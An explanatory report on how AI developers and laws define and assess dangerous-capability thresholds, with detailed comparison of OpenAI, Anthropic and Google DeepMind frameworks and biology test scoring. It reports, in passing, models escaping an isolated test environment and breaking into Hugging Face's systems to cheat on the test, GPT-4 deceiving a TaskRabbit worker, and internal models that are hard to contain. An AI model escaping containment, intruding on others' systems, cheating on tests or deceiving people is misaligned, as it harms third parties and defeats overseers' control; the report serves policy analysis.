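# Dangerous AI capabilities: how thresholds are assessed and whether real systems have crossed them

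## Dangerous capabilities, thresholds and what "in the wild" can mean

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that would make severe, large-scale harm possible or much easier. One example is the ability to break into a power company's well-defended network without human help. The models at issue are general-purpose systems, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. They learn their skills from very large amounts of training data, and their developers do not choose those skills one by one. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a company could unintentionally build a model skilled in deception, hacking or weapons design, and would need tests to find out.

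Many impressive skills are not dangerous in this sense. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a skill as dangerous only if it eases a constraint that had been holding back a would-be attacker. Whether a skill is dangerous therefore depends on the attacker. Good advice on laboratory technique may greatly help someone who has never worked in a lab, but it adds little to what a trained virologist knows. Some constraints also remain however much a model knows. For example, it can explain how to enrich uranium but cannot supply the centrifuges.

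Testers begin with a threat model, a description of who could cause a given harm, by what steps, and which of those steps AI would make easier. A threat model for a biological attack might describe a few people with undergraduate science degrees who would probably fail because they lack laboratory skill. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, describes how to base a test on a threat model. If experts think that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices, testers check whether the AI model can get novices through laboratory procedures.

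Most developers worry about the same few domains. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit research group METR, compares twelve companies' published safety policies. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, and ten cover cyberattack. Six cover AI that does AI research, where the fear is that models would improve their successors faster than people could react. Some companies group this with autonomy more broadly, such as a model copying itself to other servers and earning money to keep itself running. Manipulation, meaning the large-scale shaping of what people believe or do, is less commonly included. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include it. OpenAI tracked persuasion at first but later moved it out of its framework, and now deals with it through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

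A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy that names the capabilities it tests for and states what it will do when a model has them. The trigger is usually a capability threshold, a level of ability, described in words, at which the developer must have stronger protections in place. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a biological weapon.

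### What a test has to bring out

A model rarely performs its best at the first request. Elicitation is the effort to draw out its best performance through tools, prompting, further training or more computing time. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, had been in use for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step made it markedly better at some tasks. The model itself had not changed, so any earlier test would have understated its ability on those tasks.

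*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends that testers look for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of extra training, prompting and computing time. The paper acknowledges that there is no natural stopping point, because some further improvement is always possible, and it leaves open how much effort is enough. Failure is therefore weaker evidence than success. A model that completes a sound test has the ability, but one that fails may lack it or may not have been asked in the right way.

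Assessment is also complicated by safeguards, which are measures that stop people from using a capability for harm. They include trained refusals, monitoring, limits on access and filters, such as one that cuts off an answer when the conversation turns to growing a pathogen. On a score sheet a refusal looks much like an inability, and the Frontier Model Forum lists telling the two apart among the conditions for comparing models fairly. One way to do so is to test a helpful-only model, a version that the developer keeps for testing and has not trained to refuse harmful requests. This model will try to write attack code for a practice network when told to, so a failure is evidence about its skill. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) went further and committed the company to testing versions deliberately trained for a particular kind of misuse, to see the worst case it knew how to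 produce.

With some models, outsiders can do the same. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify. A hospital could retrain one on its own records, on its own computers, without asking the developer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that users can train the refusals away and pass the altered copy on, that the developer cannot see them do it, and that nobody can recall a release. They add that running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so at the frontier this danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

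### Capability, propensity and risk

A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are how likely it is to do them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring the difference, gives the example of a tester who offers a model a certain $10, an even chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second option pays the most on average, at $15, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. A model that takes the certain $10 may be able to work this out but still avoid risk. The researchers built tests for four propensities, including risk aversion and a willingness to make claims about things the model doesn't know. Systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed.

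A model with dangerous capabilities may help when a person asks for something harmful, or it may do something harmful that nobody asked for. These are separate propensities, and a model can have one without the other. Misalignment is also a propensity, a tendency to use abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. CSIS notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, as when it obediently helps a criminal, and that a misaligned model need not be dangerous.

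Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Both depend on factors that no test of a model can measure, such as how many people want to carry out an attack, whether they can get the materials, and how quickly defenders repair their systems. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed method for testing language models, likewise treats dangerous capability as only a potential for harm, since actual harm also depends on where a model runs, what its user wants, and what filters are placed between them. Two models with equal scores can therefore carry different risks. For example, a hacking model poses less risk if only vetted security teams can use it than if anyone can download it for free. A new model that is no better than one already in wide circulation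 also adds little danger, even if the existing danger is large. Bengio and colleagues call the risk that a release adds marginal risk.

A model can therefore have a capability that its public version will not use. Developers often offer one underlying model in several configurations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that its results on GPT-6 Astra's hacking skill came from a configuration for approved defensive security work, not from the default product. An ordinary customer who makes the same requests meets refusals and filters. But the skill is still in the model's parameters, and someone could use it by stealing them, persuading the model not to refuse, or obtaining approved access under false pretences. This is why frameworks generally base their thresholds on what a model can do when someone tries hard to elicit the capability, and why a refusal to a customer is poor evidence that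 a model is harmless.

### Three senses of "in the wild"

Saying that a dangerous capability exists "in the wild" can mean that a released model has it, that people are using it to do harm, or that a model has done harm without being asked to. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Showing that a released model has a capability requires test results obtained with strong elicitation on tasks close to the threat model, and some account of how the tested version differs from the released one. It also matters who has access, since release may mean a public product, restricted access for vetted users or a free download. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the launch of GPT-6 Astra, makes this kind of claim about cyberattack. The claim could be true even if no one has been harmed.

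Proving harmful use requires evidence from outside the laboratory, such as a developer's account logs, forensic work on a victim's network or court records. The evidence has to connect a model to particular steps of an attack, and the attack to actual damage. Ideally it would also show that the attackers could not have done as well without AI, which is much harder. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI companies' own security analyses showed malicious actors and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. This establishes use, but not that a model has crossed a capability threshold, since a criminal who has a chatbot polish a fraudulent email is also using AI to do harm, and that task requires far less capability. An absence of reports does not prove much either, because a developer can look for abuse on its own servers but, as Tse and colleagues stress,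 cannot monitor a model once people run it on theirs.

The crucial evidence for whether a model caused harm unasked is a record of what people told it to do, compared with a log of what it did. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal hacking tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the case as a combination of dangerous capability and misalignment. OpenAI had set the models a cybersecurity task, so hacking in itself was unsurprising, but nobody had asked them to attack another company. The case also shows that this sort of harm can happen before a product launch. OpenAI acknowledges this in its account of Astra, saying that protections against a model's unauthorised actions must cover internal development as well as release.

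### Early history, 2023–2024

In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, a group drawn from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, proposed that developers test their models for extreme risks, meaning harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tests of AI models at the time mostly looked at things like bias and truthfulness. The group called for two new kinds, one for dangerous capabilities and one for the propensity to use them harmfully, and listed nine capabilities to look for, from cyberattack and weapons acquisition to a model's awareness that it is being tested. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, had already tested GPT-4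 and an early Claude model for the ability to spread and sustain themselves. During that work, the team had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit.

Company policies followed within months. In September Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an idea it credits to the Alignment Research Center, the parent body of ARC Evals. The policy sorted models into safety levels loosely modelled on those for biological laboratories. Anthropic put its own models at level 2, where dangerous knowledge is either too unreliable to be useful or no better than what a search engine provides, and left level 4 undefined because it was too remote from existing systems. In December OpenAI followed with four risk categories, each graded from Low to Critical, and a rule that it would release only models it graded Medium or lower once safeguards were in place.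 At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks and to say at what point a risk would be intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. The thresholds still looked distant that year, when Google DeepMind's tests of its own models found no strong dangerous capability, but by September 2026 OpenAI was releasing a model that it rated Critical for cyberattack.

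## How thresholds are written and who decides that one has been crossed

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattack using a definition it wrote itself. Under its policy, a group of its own leaders judges whether a model meets that definition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also write and apply their own definitions. Neither EU nor California law sets a level of hacking or weapons skill at which a company must stop, so much depends on how the companies word and interpret their definitions.

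### From a threat model to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure in the most detail. OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track, and each must meet five conditions. There must be a plausible way for an AI's ability to cause the harm, and tests must be able to measure that ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to repair. Even this first step involves choice. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune magazine in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

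For each danger, OpenAI writes a threat model and then a threshold in words. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can give people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that would enable them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what those people could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI gives no figure for how much help is meaningful.

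Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean helping volunteers make a weapon. OpenAI therefore uses proxy tests, which measure something close to the dangerous ability. Its biology questions cover five stages of an attack, from having the idea to releasing the agent, and include practical problems such as finding out why a laboratory procedure failed. For the automated tests, the company sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score it treats as a sign that the model may have reached the level described in words.

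When a model scores high, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the group can discount a score from a test it considers badly designed.

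The last step is to choose safeguards. OpenAI may release a High model only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group advises on whether they do, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the decision. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. For all three dangers it tracks, OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

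*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests. A company can therefore change what a model has to do to reach a threshold without changing the threshold's wording.

Anthropic's early policy had more numerical requirements. It specified tests in advance, set aside 1% of a model's training compute for elicitation, and required a sixfold safety buffer between the models it had tested and the danger level. Anthropic dropped these requirements in October 2024, arguing that fixed tests could miss new risks or overstate old ones, and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. Its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) also records where the company fell short in the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and those in one domain had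 not been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

There is a reasonable case for this. A test written in 2023 may be useless for a 2026 model, and Anthropic found that a three-month deadline encouraged frequent testing at the expense of good testing. But outsiders can check a number more easily than a judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Biology has a similar problem. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of one such decision, found that most of the case rested on exercises run by people, in which the model failed to show expert-level ideas and strategic judgement.

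Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company sets an alert threshold below each one to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. If they find the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, they may move the alert threshold. This can correct a threshold that triggers too early, but it also lets the company change the threshold after a model has reached it. To assess AI research capabilities, Google DeepMind can use records of its own progress as well as tests, reasoning that nobody outside is likely to try harder than the company to speed up its research.

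### The three frameworks side by side

OpenAI's text is version 2, from April 2025, and the company was still using that version's definition of Critical in September 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in force since 8 July. Google DeepMind's text is version 3.1, from 17 April 2026. In the table, a zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and an exploit is a working method of attacking through a flaw.

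| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one with no human intervention | Known weapons: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. New weapons: can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Tracked level: material risk of "significant but not severe harm". Critical level: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Both include nuclear and radiological weapons |
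| Cyberattack | High: automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: develops zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | No threshold | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | High: equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles for reasons probably linked to AI | Acceleration: progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Automation: could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
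| Manipulation | Outside the framework | No threshold | Exploratory level: can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings |
| Models acting against their developers | Studied, but with no High or Critical level | Systems with enough access and skill that catastrophic sabotage is "plausible" | Tracked level: stealthy and aware enough that the company "cannot rule out" a serious loss of control |

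The sharpest difference is in the cyberattack row, where OpenAI has two levels and Anthropic has none. A model that could break into hardened systems unaided would not, for that reason alone, cross any threshold in Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic does test for hacking skill and limits who can use its strongest hacking models, but no threshold in the policy requires it to do either.

The companies set different thresholds for how much AI research must speed up. OpenAI's Critical threshold for speed is a fivefold acceleration over 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling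 the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. On speed alone, a threefold acceleration could cross Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind gives no figure.

The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares a model's help in biology with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with a world where the best available models date from 2023. An old baseline has an advantage because, if a company compared each model only with the one before, small improvements could add up to a large danger without any single model crossing a threshold.

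Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The February rewrite, version 3.0, changed the most. Earlier versions had committed the company to keep its models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delays mainly in two situations, both involving models that cross its AI research threshold: when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, and when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained catastrophic risk. It says it may also pause at other times. Version 3.0 also introduced regular Risk Reports, in which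 the company assesses the danger from its models as a whole.

The later versions changed individual thresholds. Version 3.3 revised the one for new weapons, which now depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The July version narrowed the research threshold to require that overall progress speed up. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate as easy improvements ran out, but AI tools restored it to that rate, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI had doubled the pace. The company reasons that such a trend would be more likely to continue than to accelerate sharply, and says that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, a lab could depend heavily on AI for its research and remain below the threshold.

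### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, limits the likelihood and severity of harm, so knowing what a model can do is not enough to determine whether it has crossed a risk threshold.

Invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a certain attack, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Each group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI and a 1 in 100 chance with a capable model. Without AI, the expected number of deaths is 20 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 200 a year. If all 20 groups get the model's help, it is 2,000, so the model adds 1,800. If safeguards prevent 19 of the groups from getting the model's help, the expected number is (19 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.01) × 10,000, or 290, so the model adds 90.

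The model has the same capabilities with or without the safeguards, so it crosses the same capability threshold either way. Under a risk threshold of 100 added deaths a year, a company could release it with the safeguards but not without them. The weakness of a risk threshold is that the result depends on how many groups attempt the attack. If 40 groups a year try instead of 20, and the safeguards still stop 95% of them, the model adds 180 deaths and exceeds the limit. Nobody has good figures for how many groups would try, whereas a company can at least test what its model can do.

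Google DeepMind's thresholds for misuse mix the two. It calls them capability levels but defines them by the expected harm that a model would add, and it gives no number for "severe". Omitting such numbers is common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies' policies and found that none scored even 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. They want companies to state a maximum probability and severity of harm, partly because outsiders could then see if a company later relaxed its limit.

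All three developers also allow themselves to take competitors into account. Google DeepMind may consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on such a comparison needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. This reasoning is sound for a single release but dangerous when a whole industry uses it. In the invented example, if a rival's unprotected model already helps all 20 groups, a second or third unprotected model adds no further deaths. Each company could truthfully say that its own model made no difference,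 while AI as a whole still added 1,800 expected deaths a year. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

### When nobody can rule a capability out

Companies sometimes make a precautionary designation, treating a model as over a threshold because their tests cannot show that it is under. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking skill in Astra, a model still in development. It tightened security, paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new rules, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, more than three weeks after these protections were in place, OpenAI concluded from further tests and expert assessments that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

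The drawback is that "crossed" no longer has a clear meaning. It may mean that a company has seen a model do what the threshold describes, or only that the model passed every test the company had. A company that is similarly unsure can also decide that a model has not crossed a threshold. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also believed that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again found that the next model, Mythos 5.1, fell short "with some uncertainty". A count of models that have crossed a threshold would therefore include Astra from early August and leave out both Claude models, though the companies' doubts differed less than those labels suggest.

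Whether a model reaches Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth depends on what the company knows as well as on what the model can do. The level applies when a model is aware enough of its situation, and capable enough of getting around basic oversight, that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

Precautionary language also complicated OpenAI's promise to halt. In July 2026, before the announcement about Astra, several experts interviewed for Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) argued that the models that broke into Hugging Face appeared to have already reached Critical. OpenAI had rated none of its models above High until then. The experts and OpenAI were using the same definition, which doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

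According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, while smaller runs continued. The 2025 framework had called for a halt to "further development" until OpenAI specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it said the update was still to come. The partial pause was a looser response than the framework's wording suggests, though OpenAI made its formal finding only on 1 September, in a post that also announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

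### Thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Its developer then has extra duties to assess and reduce serious risks. The developer can contest the label, and the European Commission can also apply it to a model trained with less compute.

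A developer can show that it meets these duties by signing the EU's Code of Practice. The Code, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and allows them to add other measures, such as propensities. The tiers must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier must therefore write a higher one. Astra has now reached Critical, the highest cyberattack level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

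California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework and describe how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk as a material chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It does not set the companies' thresholds for them. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

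The companies have also separated their legal documents from their better-known policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal compliance, while its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on compute. Anthropic likewise has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. It is therefore uncertain how far a court would enforce the promises in the better-known policies.

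Compute is a practical legal trigger because a developer can estimate it before training ends and it is harder to dispute than skill. Anthropic has also used it to signal when to repeat a full set of tests. But it is a weak proxy for capability. It doesn't show what a model learned, so a model trained mainly on video and another trained mainly on computer code could have equal totals and very different hacking skills. Algorithms also improve. If they became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, an ability that took 10^25 operations this year would take about 3.3 × 10^24 the next, and a model with that ability would fall below the EU's line. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one. And much of a model's ability now comes from methods that use less training, as OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework, or from tools and extra computing time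 that users add afterwards.

### Who makes the decision, and who can check it

At Anthropic, staff experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, except where the decision relies heavily on comparison with competitors. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Google DeepMind's framework assigns decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming an office or committee.

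Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and since April 2026 it has had to approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. They can publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

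In the autumn of 2026 both companies went further and let outside assessors work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work full-time inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot block them. Its other outside evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed by bringing in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask the group to delay publication.

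These arrangements make it harder for a company to hide or misread its own evidence. An embedded assessor may notice that a test was too easy, or that staff gave a worrying result little weight, and can tell the public. But under the companies' published policies, their executives still set the rating and decide whether to release the model.

### The dispute over self-set limits

The most detailed published grading of the frameworks is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most of the twelve scored zero on having a dedicated executive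 risk officer.

These figures measure whether companies wrote down a commitment, not how good it was or whether they acted on it. The scoring involved judgement, and three of the graders had helped write the earlier paper that supplied the benchmark. The grading predates the 2026 revisions by Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its more lasting finding is that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to predict what they will do or to show afterwards that they broke a promise. METR's comparison of the same twelve companies found that eight had at least set out conditions for halting development.

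Critics' main objection is that companies can change a limit as they approach it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that without a record of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision corrects a commitment or weakens it. Anthropic publishes such a record, which is why outsiders can debate its narrowing of the research threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of the company's framework since May 2024. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, the latest version raised some standards by tracking certain risks earlier and recommending stronger protection against theft for models that people could misuse.

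*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, takes a middle position on Anthropic's February rewrite. It argues that admitting constraints is better than keeping promises that a company will not honour. But it also raises the worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and points out that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. This seems fair, because dropping an unrealistic promise makes a company easier to believe but also takes away a standard the public could hold it to.

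Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies have had trouble containing or controlling them in tests. Some employees believe the problems can be solved, while others want training to stop. Staff have also discussed keeping future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back.

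## Biology tests scored against experts

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High for biological and chemical weapons largely because of four written tests. The model answered questions about laboratory work, and the company compared its scores with those of scientists. Such tests are cheap and safe, since nobody handles a pathogen, and a developer can repeat them on every new model. But the High threshold describes a person with basic training making a weapon, and inferring that from a test score requires several assumptions.

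### From an exam question to a warning sign

The first assumption is that learning to work in a laboratory is one of the main obstacles for a novice. OpenAI makes this assumption in its system card for Astra, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests. Much of laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a procedure and rarely write down. Much of the rest is troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed. If OpenAI is right, a model that troubleshoots like an expert could give a novice help that would otherwise come from an experienced colleague.

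The best-known test of this skill belongs to SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions and checked one another's work. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page on tests of this capability, explains that the focus is on viruses because, although people could misuse most kinds of microbe, one class of virus is the most likely to cause a global catastrophe.

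Each of the 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists between four and ten statements about it. The model must select every true statement and no false ones, and it gets no credit for a partly correct answer. A random guess is therefore right about 6% of the time when there are four statements (16 possible combinations) and about 0.1% of the time when there are ten (1,024 combinations).

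SecureBio recruited 36 expert virologists as a human baseline, and they averaged 22.1%. The average is low because the marking is harsh and the questions are meant to be hard even for people in the field. OpenAI then set its indicative threshold at 31%, near the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. It rounded this from 30.8%, the published figure for the 78th percentile.

The choice of the 80th percentile doesn't follow from any threat model. A novice might gain a lot from advice as good as an average virologist's, which would justify a threshold of 22%. A company that thought only outstanding advice could make up for missing experience would set it higher. The groups of experts used as baselines are also small. Only 12 scientists took one of OpenAI's other tests, so the scores of two or three people largely determined its threshold.

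### Astra's marks

Two of the other three tests for the High level also ask about failed experiments. For ProtocolQA, the question writers put serious errors into well-known published procedures. OpenAI made this test harder by requiring written answers instead of multiple choice. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used, changing several steps of any that came from a publication, and then wrote three questions about each. The answers are not online, so a model cannot have memorised them.

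The fourth test, of tacit knowledge, has 60 multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. They focus on points that only people with hands-on experience or contacts in the field would be likely to know. The threshold is the experts' consensus score of 80%, which is how often their most common answer to a question was right. This is different from the 80th percentile, because a group's most common answer is often better than a typical member's.

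| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Refusals counted as correct | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | 60.2% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | 43.1% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | 86.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | 57.0% |

OpenAI published the first two scores in each row. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that refusals account for the whole difference.

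Astra scored far above the expert threshold in virology but well below it on ProtocolQA, where 19 scientists set the baseline. Oddly, it did worse, relative to experts, on errors in well-known published procedures than on errors in private ones. Different people took the two tests, so the baselines may explain part of the contrast.

OpenAI counted Astra as passing three of four thresholds and concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. However, OpenAI thinks two of the tests Astra passed, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, may be close to saturation, where a test can no longer tell strong models apart, and it may retire both. That would leave one test above its threshold and one below, and the case for High would rest mostly on the virology result. Astra passed the virology test by such a wide margin that the result would be the same if the threshold were the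 average expert instead of the 80th percentile.

### What to do with a refusal

Astra refused to answer more often than earlier models on some of these tests. On the tacit-knowledge test, the score can depend heavily on how refusals are marked.

Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, or 63.3%, which is below the 80% threshold. It refused to answer another 16 or gave deliberately incomplete answers. OpenAI counts those 16 as correct because the model might have known all the answers, which raises the score to 54 out of 60, or 90%. SecureBio, which ran its own tests on Astra, leaves them out, which would make the score 38 out of 44, or 86.4%.

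SecureBio's method always gives a figure between the other two, or equal to one of them. In effect, it assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. This might overestimate or underestimate the model's score, because a model is most likely to refuse the most sensitive questions, which may be easier or harder than the rest. To reach 48 out of 60, Astra would have had to know the answers to 10 of the 16. Guessing at random among the four choices would have given it about four more correct answers and a score of 70%.

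Whether Astra passed this test depends on what it knew about 16 questions that it did not properly answer. On the other three tests, the choice of how to score such questions does not change the outcome, as the table shows. OpenAI calls its figure a conservative upper bound. That is a sensible choice for a company deciding whether to add protections, because it errs towards caution, but it is a poor choice for measuring progress. OpenAI warns that some of Astra's reported scores changed sharply from those of earlier models mostly because of its safety training rather than a change in its abilities.

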